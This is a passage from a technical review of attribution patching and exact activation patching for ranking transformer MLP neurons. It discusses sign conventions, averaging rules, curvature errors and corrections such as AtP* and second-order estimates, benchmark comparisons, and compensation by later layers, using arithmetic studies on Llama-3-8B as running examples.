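If the model were linear, the gradient would be the same on both runs, and the two scores would differ only in sign. Real models are nonlinear, so the scores can also differ in size. Suppose the gradient of the neuron in the worked example is 0.4 on the clean run but 0.1 on the corrupted run. Its noising score is −1.0, but its denoising score is 2.5 × 0.1 = +0.25.

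Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two components, written as formulas, shows how such a gap can arise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two neurons, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- If the answer needs both neurons, the metric might be $M = ab$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. The first neuron scores −1 for noising and 0 for denoising.
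- If either neuron is enough, the metric might be $M = a + b - ab$. The gradient is now $1 - b$, which is 0 on the clean run and 1 on the corrupted run. The first neuron scores 0 for noising and +1 for denoising.

All four scores equal the exact patching effects, so the approximation did not cause the disagreement between noising and denoising here. Ranking neurons by clean gradients tends to miss those whose effect other neurons can replace, while ranking them by corrupted gradients tends to miss those that only have an effect in combination with others. Both rankings use the same activations, so a researcher who has tracked gradients in both forward passes can compute the second set of scores with one more backward pass. Neither of the two running studies reports both sets.

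The estimates may be less reliable for denoising. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, Kramár and colleagues found that an improved version of attribution patching did notably worse when they judged it against exact denoising effects instead of noising effects. They had no satisfactory explanation. They tested attention components, so the result may not apply to MLP neurons.

The sign of a score also depends on the metric. Naganna's metric rises as the corrupted answer becomes more likely, so noising a helpful neuron gives a positive score. The neuron in the worked example would score +0.5 instead of −1.0, because a small change in the logit difference changes that metric by −0.5 times as much. From here on, a positive score means the neuron supports the clean answer, whichever convention produced it.

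### Keeping or dropping the sign

A neuron's effect can be positive on one prompt and negative on another, but the sign doesn't change merely because the neuron favours the clean answer in one case and the corrupted answer in the other. For example, the Llama-3-8B neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 has a positive effect in both of these cases. If the clean prompt is "226 − 68 =", the neuron is active there and supports the right answer, 158. If the clean prompt is "226 + 68 =", the neuron is active only on the corrupted prompt, where it supports 158 over 294. The activation difference and the gradient both change sign between the two cases, so their product is still positive.

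A neuron's attribution scores differ in sign across prompts when it follows a rule that is right for some problems and wrong for others. For example, a neuron might be active when the second operand is odd and raise the logits of odd numbers. It helps on "86 + 15" (corrupted to "86 + 16"), because the right answer, 101, is odd and the corrupted answer, 102, is even. It hurts on "85 + 15" (corrupted to "85 + 16"), because the right answer is 100 and the neuron raises the logit of the corrupted answer, 101. If it scores +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average score is 0.

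The studies handle such neurons in different ways:

- De Varda and colleagues average the signed scores and take the top 1% of neurons. Opposite effects cancel, so the odd-number neuron drops out, and so does any neuron that consistently works against the answer.
- Han and colleagues add up the signed scores and then discard every neuron whose total is not positive. For a short list, this should select the same neurons as a signed ranking. Their lists contain between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, about 0.1% of each model, and far more neurons than that probably have positive totals.
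- Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging. The odd-number neuron then scores 1 and ranks high. A neuron that scores −0.5 on every prompt ranks level with one that scores +0.5 on every prompt.

Kramár and colleagues chose absolute values because they had seen positive and negative effects cancel frequently. They measure this with a cancellation ratio, where $I_j$ is the neuron's effect on prompt pair $j$:

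$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_j I_j\right|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The ratio is 0 if the effects all have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. A neuron with effects of 2, 1 and −1 has a ratio of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers did not measure how many important components a signed average would have missed.

Their choice of absolute scores suits their purpose of making a shortlist for exact patching, which can rule out a neuron that doesn't belong on the shortlist but can't recover one that was left out. Absolute scores have a serious drawback for comparing formats, because a neuron that supports the right answer in digits and opposes it in number words would rank high in both formats and count as shared. Signed scores distinguish this neuron from one that supports the right answer in both formats, and the cancellation ratio can flag neurons whose large effects cancel out in the average.

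### Averaging over prompts

De Varda's group ranks neurons by the plain mean of their scores. Han's group uses the sum, which gives the same order when every neuron has a score for every prompt. The mean is easy to interpret because it estimates the average effect of patching the neuron, but a few extreme prompts can dominate it. This is especially likely with de Varda's rescaled metric, which magnifies effects on problems where the model's preference barely changes between the two prompts. A neuron that scores 2 on one such problem and 0 on 99 others has the same mean as a neuron that scores 0.02 on all 100.

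Naganna's group ranks each neuron by the mean of its scores across prompts plus one standard deviation. The stated aim is to favour neurons whose effects are both large and consistent. But when two neurons have the same mean, adding the standard deviation ranks the less consistent one higher. A neuron with a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.05, so it outranks a neuron with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which gets 0.03, even though the first neuron has no effect on average.

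Two other rules do favour consistency. Both use the standard error, which indicates how far the mean might move if the researcher drew a different sample of prompts. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so with 100 prompts it is a tenth of the standard deviation. One rule divides the mean by the standard error. The other subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the mean to get a lower bound, a value that the true mean probably exceeds. With a multiple of 1.645, the bound has roughly 95% confidence. The table applies the four rules to invented neurons, each scored on 100 prompts:

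| Neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus deviation | Mean divided by standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Steady | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 20 | 0.018 |
| Weak but very steady | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 40 | 0.002 |
| Specialist | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 1.8 | 0.001 |

Dividing by the standard error puts the weak neuron first, although its effect is only a tenth of the steady neuron's. This quotient measures how certain we can be that the effect differs from zero, and we can be very certain of a tiny effect. The lower bound accounts for both size and certainty, and ranks the steady neuron first. Kramár's mean of absolute scores, which is not in the table, has a similar weakness to the mean plus the deviation. If the erratic neuron's scores follow a bell curve, their average absolute value is about 0.04, twice the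 steady neuron's.

The specialist is the hardest case. It scores 0.5 on three of the 100 prompts and 0 on the rest, as a neuron might if it responded only to results between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues' findings suggest that arithmetic depends on many such neurons. Naganna's group chose prompts with answers as varied as possible, so each specialist should matter for only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that mattered for only one prompt, such as one with a particular name, and point out that averaging gives such components little weight.

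This is a better argument for Naganna's rule than consistency. Adding the standard deviation moves specialists up the list, while using the lower bound moves them down. But the rule can't distinguish a specialist from an erratic neuron, because both have a large deviation. A more direct way to find specialists is to group the problems by the size of the result, calculate a lower bound within each group and rank each neuron by its best group. This requires more than 100 prompts, because the mean of a group with few problems is very uncertain. The groups must also be the same in every format, or the lists may differ because the problems contain different numbers.

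The choice of rule probably has a limited effect on Naganna's final lists. It only determines which 2,000 neurons in each layer (14% of the layer in Llama-3-8B) go on to exact patching. The final ranking uses the average of the exact effects, with no standard deviation added. An erratic neuron that passes the first stage will therefore drop down the final list, and a steady neuron is lost only if it falls outside the top 14%. The same rule would matter much more in a study like de Varda's, which takes its lists directly from the attribution scores.

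Saving every neuron's score on every prompt lets researchers compare the rules without running the model again. For Llama-3-8B and 100 prompt pairs, that is about 46 million scores, which take up less than 200 megabytes at four bytes each.

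## When attribution scores are wrong, and how to correct them

In a real model, the metric rarely changes at a constant rate as a neuron's activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. The straight-line estimate can therefore be too large or too small, or have the wrong sign.

### Where the error comes from

One cause is saturation. Many functions inside a transformer have flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two earlier tokens, and the first token's attention score exceeds the second's by a margin $m$. The weight on the first token is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$. At a margin of 5, the weight is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.0066. If a patch lowers the margin to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.493. The straight-line estimate of the change is −5 × 0.0066 = −0.033, about a fifteenth of the real change. Kramár and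 colleagues found many such errors among Pythia-12B's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine these margins.

This procedure scores an MLP neuron after its own nonlinear function, so the function causes no error. But the neuron's output still passes through attention heads and other neurons in later layers, any of which may be saturated.

Another cause is cancellation within a single prompt. A neuron can affect the answer directly, through the unembedding, and indirectly, through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose noising a neuron changes the metric by −1.0 directly and by +0.9 through a later layer, so the exact effect is −0.1. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect effect by just 10%, it estimates that effect as +0.99 and the total as −0.01, a tenth of the exact value. Kramár's group checked three neurons whose effects attribution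 patching had greatly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error cannot have come from direct and indirect effects cancelling.

Both causes are special cases of curvature, meaning that the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the next term of the Taylor expansion to measure it. With $\delta = a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}$, the exact effect of a patch is

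$$M(a_{\text{clean}}+\delta) - M(a_{\text{clean}}) = \delta\,M'(a_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 M''(a_{\text{clean}}) + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution estimate. For the neuron in the earlier worked example, $\delta$ is −2.5 and the gradient on the clean run is 0.4, so the estimate is −1.0. Suppose the gradient rises linearly from 0.4 to 0.8 as the activation falls. The second derivative is then 0.4 / −2.5 = −0.16, and the second term is ½ × 6.25 × (−0.16) = −0.5. The remainder is zero, so the exact effect is −1.5 and the attribution estimate leaves out a third of it.

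The 0.8 is the gradient after changing only this neuron. The denoising score uses a different gradient, taken on the corrupted run, where every other activation has changed too. Averaging the noising and denoising scores therefore does not reliably correct for curvature.

### The two corrections in AtP\*

Kramár's group proposed separate corrections for saturated attention and for cancellation, and called attribution patching with both of them AtP\*.

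The first, the query-key correction, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query it is

$$\text{score} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the list of weights that the head gives to earlier tokens. In the example above, the calculation would use the real drop of 0.493 instead of 0.033. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. It does nothing for MLP neurons, however. It replaces the scores of the queries and keys themselves, while the gradient that reaches earlier neurons still goes through the flat part of the curve.

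The correction for cancellation, GradDrop, does apply to MLP neurons. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and combines the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\,\delta\,\frac{\partial M^{(\ell)}}{\partial a}\right|$$

Here $M^{(\ell)}$ indicates that layer $\ell$ is blocked. In a model with 32 layers, the neuron with a direct effect of −1.0 and an estimated indirect effect of +0.99 is scored as follows. Blocking the later layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an effect of size 1.0, blocking the neuron's own layer leaves 0, and blocking each of the other 30 leaves 0.01. These sizes sum to 1.3, and dividing by 31 gives a score of 0.042. The exact size is 0.1, so the score is still too low, but it is four times as large as the plain estimate of 0.01.

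GradDrop needs 32 backward passes per prompt pair for Llama-3-8B instead of one, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues tested it on a single pair of prompts that asked Pythia-12B for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, and it greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. The benefit shrank when they averaged over many pairs, because effects that cancel in one prompt often don't cancel in another. They recommend attribution patching without either correction for neurons scored over many prompts.

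The two arithmetic studies used as running examples average over many prompts, so they probably lose little by leaving out GradDrop. Using GradDrop would also remove the sign of each score, because its formula takes absolute values.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients measures the gradient at several points between the two activations, not only at the clean end. The exact effect of a patch is the activation difference multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

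$$M(a_{\text{clean}}+\delta) - M(a_{\text{clean}}) = \delta\int_0^1 M'(a_{\text{clean}} + t\delta)\,dt$$

In the worked example, the gradient rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8, so its average is 0.6 and the effect is −2.5 × 0.6 = −1.5. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over $S$ steps.

Integrated gradients for isolated components is slow because each component needs its own path, with all other components left alone. Zhang and Wang estimate that 10 steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. An exact patch needs only one forward pass per head. The method is useful as a theoretical reference, but it saves no computation compared with exact patching.

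EAP-IG, a version for the connections between components, avoids this cost by moving all the activations from clean to corrupted together. It takes $S$ forward and backward passes per prompt however many components there are, but it answers a different question. The two-neuron examples from the previous section show how:

- If the answer needs both neurons ($M = ab$), the gradient for the first neuron is $b$. As both activations fall together from 1 to 0, that gradient averages 0.5.
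- If either neuron is enough ($M = a + b - ab$), the gradient is $1 - b$. It rises from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5.

Moving everything together gives each neuron half the credit in both cases, while noising one neuron at a time gives it full credit in the first case and none in the second. Moving everything together can therefore find a neuron that has a backup, which single-neuron noising misses. This could help when comparing formats, because a neuron might have a backup in one format but not the other. But the resulting score doesn't estimate the effect of patching a single neuron, so the two won't necessarily match.

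### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang correct the attribution estimate by adding the second term of the expansion. To decide which estimates need correcting, they calculate a reliability score, which is the size of the second term relative to the first:

$$R = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 M''(a_{\text{clean}})\right|}{\left|\delta\,M'(a_{\text{clean}})\right|}$$

The neuron in the worked example has a reliability score of 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. When the score is near 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate and may reverse its sign.

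An attention head's activation is a list of numbers, so the second derivative with respect to it is a matrix, called the Hessian. The correction needs only the product of this matrix and the activation difference. A program can compute that product without building the matrix, by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference and then differentiating the result. The forward pass and two backward passes took 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

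Adding one term is not enough when the curve bends sharply. In the attention example, the second-order term is −0.082, which moves the estimate from −0.033 to −0.115, when the true change is −0.493. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculates both derivatives at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac{\delta}{K}M'(a_k) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\delta}{K}\right)^{2}M''(a_k)\right],\qquad a_k = a_{\text{clean}} + \frac{k\,\delta}{K}$$

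With five steps, the estimate is −0.489, which is almost exact. In general, the upper bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

Zhang and Wang combine these parts into a procedure that they call Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score is above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with the second-order correction.

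In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of the flagged ones were off by that much.

One problem with the procedure is that the reliability score and the correction use the same number, $\delta^2 M''$. A researcher who has calculated it for every component in order to flag some of them has already done the computation needed to correct them all. Flagging saves computation only if the correction takes more computation, as the multi-step version or an exact patch does.

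The other problem is how to calculate the correction for many components at once. Zhang and Wang define it by each component's own curvature, but they describe computing one product for all components together and taking each component's share, which includes interactions with the other components. For example, if the answer depends on the product of two neurons ($M = ab$), each first-order estimate is −1, which is correct, and each neuron's own second derivative is 0, so the correction should be 0. The joint product instead adds 0.5 to each estimate, changing it to −0.5. Calculating the correction for one neuron at a time avoids this error but takes more computation than patching the neuron, so an exact patch is the better fix for individual neurons.

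### How large the errors are for neurons

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching for several kinds of component. The table gives the median relative error, so half of the individual estimates were further off than this:

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
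| MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Whole MLP blocks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
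| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

This procedure relies on scores for neurons after the nonlinearity, where the estimates were already close and the correction barely changed them. Estimates for whole blocks and the residual stream were much less accurate, probably because patching them makes a larger change, and a linear estimate gets less accurate as the change grows.

For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang's table suggests that most of the error comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity, although they conclude that most of it arises in the network after the patched component. Patching a neuron just before its nonlinearity has the same actual effect as patching it just after, so only the estimate can differ. In Pythia-2.8B, computing the score after the nonlinearity instead of before it reduced the error from 35.4% to 6.2%. Last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M provide similar evidence.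 Their scores, computed before the nonlinearity, had an error of about 33% with the answer's logit as the metric, although only a final normalisation and the unembedding come after them.

The argument against local curvature rests partly on a test that may have been unfair. If $z$ is the value before the nonlinear function $f$, and $h = f(z)$ is the activation, then

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(h)\,f''(z) + M''(h)\,f'(z)^2$$

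The first part is the local curvature, $f''(z)$, multiplied by the neuron's gradient, $M'(h)$, and the second comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang tried to correct the scores with $f''(z)$ alone and got errors above 750%. Their correction leaves out $M'(h)$, so it can be as large for a neuron that has no effect on the answer as for one that matters a great deal. It was therefore likely to do poorly even if local curvature was the main cause of the errors in the original scores. Scoring the neuron after the nonlinearity removes the first part completely, without extra computation.

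These results may not carry over to the arithmetic studies. The neurons came from GPT-2 and Pythia, which have ungated MLPs, while in the gated Llama and Gemma models Zhang and Wang scored only attention heads. Most of the prompts asked for facts, and the researchers corrupted them by replacing one token with a random one. If a gated neuron is recorded by its value after the gate is multiplied in, the gate and its nonlinear function both come before the point of measurement. The estimates should therefore also be good for gated neurons, but this would need checking with exact patches.

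### How well the scores agree with exact patching

In one of the first comparisons, in 2023, Syed and colleagues plotted attribution scores against exact effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The squared correlation, $R^2$, was 0.27, so the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. On average, the exact effect was about half the estimate. For the connections with the most exaggerated scores, as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, the metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. Attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than an exact-patching method did, so a ranking can apparently be useful even when the scores are inaccurate.

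Later results for attention heads vary widely with the prompts. Zhang and Wang measured how many of the top five heads by exact patching were also in the top five by attribution score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap averaged 77.6% when the model completed a sentence with the right name, but 46.2% when it completed a fact. The two tasks also used different kinds of corruption, which may account for some of the gap.

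For example, one head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names and has an exact effect of 0.765, which makes it the seventh most important of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect as 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so it would be missing from a top-20 list. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true value but moves the head to 12th place. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

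The correction can also increase the error. When Pythia-410M completed sentences with names, the error on the five most important heads rose from 22.3% to 47.5% after one correction step, then fell to 18.0% after five. Integrated gradients gave a similar error, 17.3% after 10 steps. In theory, more steps should bring that error close to zero, but it was 18.5% with 35 steps. Some of the measured error therefore probably isn't caused by the curve between the two activations.

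How closely attribution patching agrees with exact patching also varies between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions in the same ways for both models and scored whole layers in the part of each that generates movements. Attribution patching closely matched exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Layers are harder to approximate than neurons, but the result is still a reason to check every model separately.

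### Alternative methods and benchmarks

Another method, GIM by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through the attention softmax, because the softmax makes plain gradients underestimate some components. Unlike the query-key correction, this can change the scores of earlier neurons. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.6% for heads, and from 35.2% to 31.4% for neurons before the nonlinearity. But in 12 of 13 larger comparisons, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on the five most important heads. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to find faithful sets of connections, not to estimate each component's effect.

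They also tested AtP\*, which reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. This result may not apply to the original method, because they used their own reimplementation and their description of GradDrop, as suppressing components whose activation changes region, differs from Kramár's published formula. They did not test RelP (relevance patching), which replaces the ordinary gradient with another attribution rule, because it works at a different level of detail.

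A benchmark can show whether better estimates lead to better circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has two measures for this. One selects connections by signed score and measures how much of the model's performance they recover, so higher is better. The other selects by absolute score and measures how far the result departs from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang ran four methods on six combinations of model and task, three of which were:

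| Model and task | Measure | Plain attribution | EAP-IG | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing names | Recovery | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| GPT-2, completing names | Departure | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing names | Recovery | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing names | Departure | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
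| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | Recovery | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | Departure | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction beat plain attribution and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six combinations. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on names, where EAP-IG recovered the most performance and plain attribution departed least from the full model. EAP-IG beat plain attribution on recovery in all six combinations, but on departure in only three. A method's ranking can therefore depend on whether the test keeps the sign of the scores.

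The GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma models in these tests are ordinary trained models, so nobody knows for certain which connections belong in the correct circuit. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, uses partly synthetic transformers with a known causal structure, which allows a more direct check. MIB includes an InterpBench model, but Zhang and Wang did not report results on it. Their MIB results concern connections and don't establish which method best ranks individual MLP neurons.

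### When the error differs between formats

Some error in the scores is tolerable when comparing formats, as long as it is the same in each. If it differs, a shared neuron can drop out of one format's list. Suppose noising the neuron from the worked example lowers the metric by 1.5 for both digits and words. For digits, the metric is close to linear, so the neuron scores 1.5. For words, the metric has the curvature described above, so the neuron scores 1.0. If the cutoff is 1.2, the neuron makes the digit list but not the word list, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model uses it only for digits.

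The size of the activation difference alone could produce such a gap. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the first-order estimate but quadruples the second-order term. For the neuron in the worked example, a difference of −5.0 instead of −2.5 would make both the estimate and the second-order term −2.0, and the reliability score would rise from 0.5 to 1. If changing the sign moves activations further in one format than in another, the scores in that format will probably be less accurate.

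The metric can also behave differently for digits and words. De Varda's metric reduces to a difference between two logits when 66 and 22 are single tokens. It doesn't for words, because the model predicts the second token of "sixty-six" after "sixty" and that of "twenty-two" after "twenty". The log-probability of each second token flattens out when the model is confident of that token. A neuron at the end of the prompt can affect the predictions of these tokens only through attention, which adds another nonlinear step. Both differences would probably make the estimates less accurate for words than for digits.

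Such errors matter more for de Varda's lists, which come directly from attribution scores, than for Naganna's, which are based on exact patches of a large shortlist. Naganna's group also works on late layers, where curvature can build up over less of the network. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature changed much less along the patch for heads in late layers than for heads in early ones, but they found no clear trend in Gemma-2-2B.

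A researcher can measure the error in each format by exactly patching the same sample of neurons in all of them and comparing the results with the attribution scores. The sample should include neurons just above and just below the cutoff, where errors are most likely to change the list. For 400 neurons and 100 prompt pairs, this takes 40,000 runs per format, less than a thousandth of the number needed to patch every neuron in Llama-3-8B. If the scores throughout one format are too low by a similar factor, its ranking is still sound, but a fixed cutoff would exclude too many neurons. If the errors vary from neuron to neuron, the ranking itself is unreliable. Guided-AP, another method by Zhang, Wang and a colleague, estimates the systematic part of the error from a few exact patches and adjusts the remaining scores. A researcher could fit it separately for each format, but should keep back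 some of the sample's exact patches to test the adjustment.

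## Confirming candidates with activation patching

Attribution scores are estimates, so the second stage measures the real effects of the most promising neurons. Naganna and colleagues take the 2,000 neurons with the highest attribution scores in each layer and patch them one at a time. They average each neuron's exact noising effect over the same 100 prompts used for the attribution scores, rerank the neurons by that average and keep the top 200 in each layer.

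Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. It removes neurons with exaggerated scores but can't recover neurons whose scores were too low for the shortlist.

### What the second stage costs

In Llama-3-8B, Naganna's shortlists cover 16 layers, from 16 to 31. Patching 2,000 neurons per layer on 100 prompts takes 3.2 million runs for one format and one operator. Patching all 14,336 neurons per layer would take 22.9 million. For three formats and four operators, the totals are 38.4 million and 275 million.

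A patched run can take much less computation than a full pass through the model. The patch changes one layer at the last position, so the values in earlier layers and at earlier positions stay the same, and a program can store them once per prompt. Patching neuron $i$ adds $(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,v_i$ to the residual stream, and only the layers above the neuron's layer have to run again, for a single token. A neuron in layer 16 needs 15 more layers and a neuron in layer 31 needs none, so the average across these layers is 7.5 out of the model's 32. The program can also process many patched neurons in one batch.

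With these savings, even the 22.9 million runs take less computation than processing a text of seven million tokens, which is a modest job for one GPU. A study that scores only the last position could therefore patch every neuron in the late layers without a shortlist. The shortlist matters more in larger searches. De Varda's group scores all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 problems. Patching every neuron in that search would take about 918 million runs per format, and more for answers of several tokens.

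### How long the shortlist should be

To judge whether the shortlist is long enough, the researcher can check the attribution ranks of the neurons that made the final list. If 195 of the 200 came from the first 800 candidates, a shortlist of 2,000 was probably long enough. If 40 of them ranked between 1,500 and 2,000, more such neurons probably lie just beyond the cutoff, and the researcher should extend the shortlist. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on Pythia-12B, attribution patching badly underestimated a small minority of components, so a researcher who can accept missing a tenth of the important components needs fewer patching runs than one who must find them all.

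A neuron can make the shortlist in one format and narrowly miss it in another. For example, a neuron that ranks 1,900th in symbols and 2,100th in code gets an exact effect only in symbols. Patching every neuron that is on any format's shortlist, in all formats, prevents this. With three formats, it takes at most three times as many runs.

### Testing what the shortlist missed

Kramár and colleagues propose a test that puts an upper limit on the effects still hidden among the remaining neurons. It needs relatively few runs because each one patches a random group of neurons at once. For layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B, it would work as follows:

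1. Set aside the 32,000 shortlisted neurons. This leaves 197,376.
2. Draw a prompt pair at random and form a group by including each remaining neuron with a small probability $p$. With $p = 0.01$, a group contains about 1,974 neurons.
3. Patch the whole group and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat with new groups and prompts. After 10,000 runs, each neuron has appeared in about 100 groups and been absent from about 9,900.
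5. For each neuron, subtract the average effect of the groups without it from the average effect of the groups with it. The difference, $d$, estimates the neuron's own effect, since the other neurons are equally likely to appear in both kinds of group.
6. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and test whether the neuron's true effect could be that large:

$$t = \frac{\theta - |d|}{\text{standard error of } d}$$

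7. Find the smallest $\theta$ that the test rules out for every neuron.

Suppose the groups' effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure). The standard error of $d$ is then about 0.02, and chance alone would make the largest difference among nearly 200,000 neurons about 0.09. Ruling out an effect with 99% confidence requires a $t$ of about 2.4, so the limit is 0.09 + 2.4 × 0.02, or about 0.14. Testing so many neurons doesn't weaken this confidence, because the test has to rule out $\theta$ for every neuron.

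A limit of 0.14 may be too high. If the weakest neuron on the final list has an effect of 0.02, the list could still be missing neurons with larger effects. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.02 would take about 490,000 runs, less than a sixth of the 3.2 million for the shortlist.

Interactions between neurons cause an error that more runs don't remove, because the test assumes that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Kramár and colleagues show that, for interactions between pairs, the error in $d$ equals $p$ times the sum of the neuron's interactions with all the others. If those interactions add up to −3 and $p$ is 0.01, the estimate is off by −0.03. This is a reason to keep the groups small, although smaller groups require more runs.

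The limit also applies to a neuron's average effect over the prompts, so the test could miss the specialist in the earlier table, whose average is 0.015, even with a limit of 0.02. Testing groups of similar problems separately would be safer.

### Why an exact effect can mislead

Exact patching still changes one neuron at a time, so redundancy and dependence between neurons can distort the ranking. Suppose two neurons, A and B, account for the whole gap of 10 between the clean and corrupted prompts. The table compares separate and joint patches in three cases:

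| Patch | Either neuron is enough | Both are needed | Their effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| Noising B | 0 | −10 | −4 |
| Noising both | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Denoising A | +10 | 0 | +6 |
| Denoising B | +10 | 0 | +4 |
| Denoising both | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Noising both neurons together has an effect of −10 in each case, but the separate effects add up to 0 if either neuron is enough and to −20 if both are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these cases OR and AND gates, and calls the case where the separate effects add up to the real total an ADDER gate. It concludes that noising-based methods can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates.

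Naganna's group uses noising in both stages, so its lists probably leave out some redundant neurons. Clean gradients tend to keep these neurons off the shortlist, so finding them would require adding the neurons with the highest denoising scores to the shortlist and then denoising the shortlisted neurons.

Redundancy can also make two formats look more different than they are. If either A or B is enough for digits but both are necessary for number words, noising them one at a time identifies them only for number words, although the model uses them in both formats.

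### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also hide a neuron's effect by compensating for the patch. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. The earlier figure of about 70% comes from this study. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which surprised the researchers because dropout switches off random units during training and could encourage redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the logit of the most likely token.

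Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads on a broad sample of training text and studied how the rest of the model compensated. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and varied from head to head. Part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of the output of earlier components. Disabling such a component leaves these neurons with less to erase, which offsets some of the loss.

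Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general works like this. In their view, the compensating components don't switch on after damage but oppose the signal all along, as counterweights. To test this, they asked four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then moved the core neurons' activations gradually from their normal values to those from the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of each later component:

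$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value. "Own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. In an invented example with an own contribution of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of −0.3, a neuron opposes the right answer by 0.2 in the intact model and supports it by 0.4 once the signal is reversed. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

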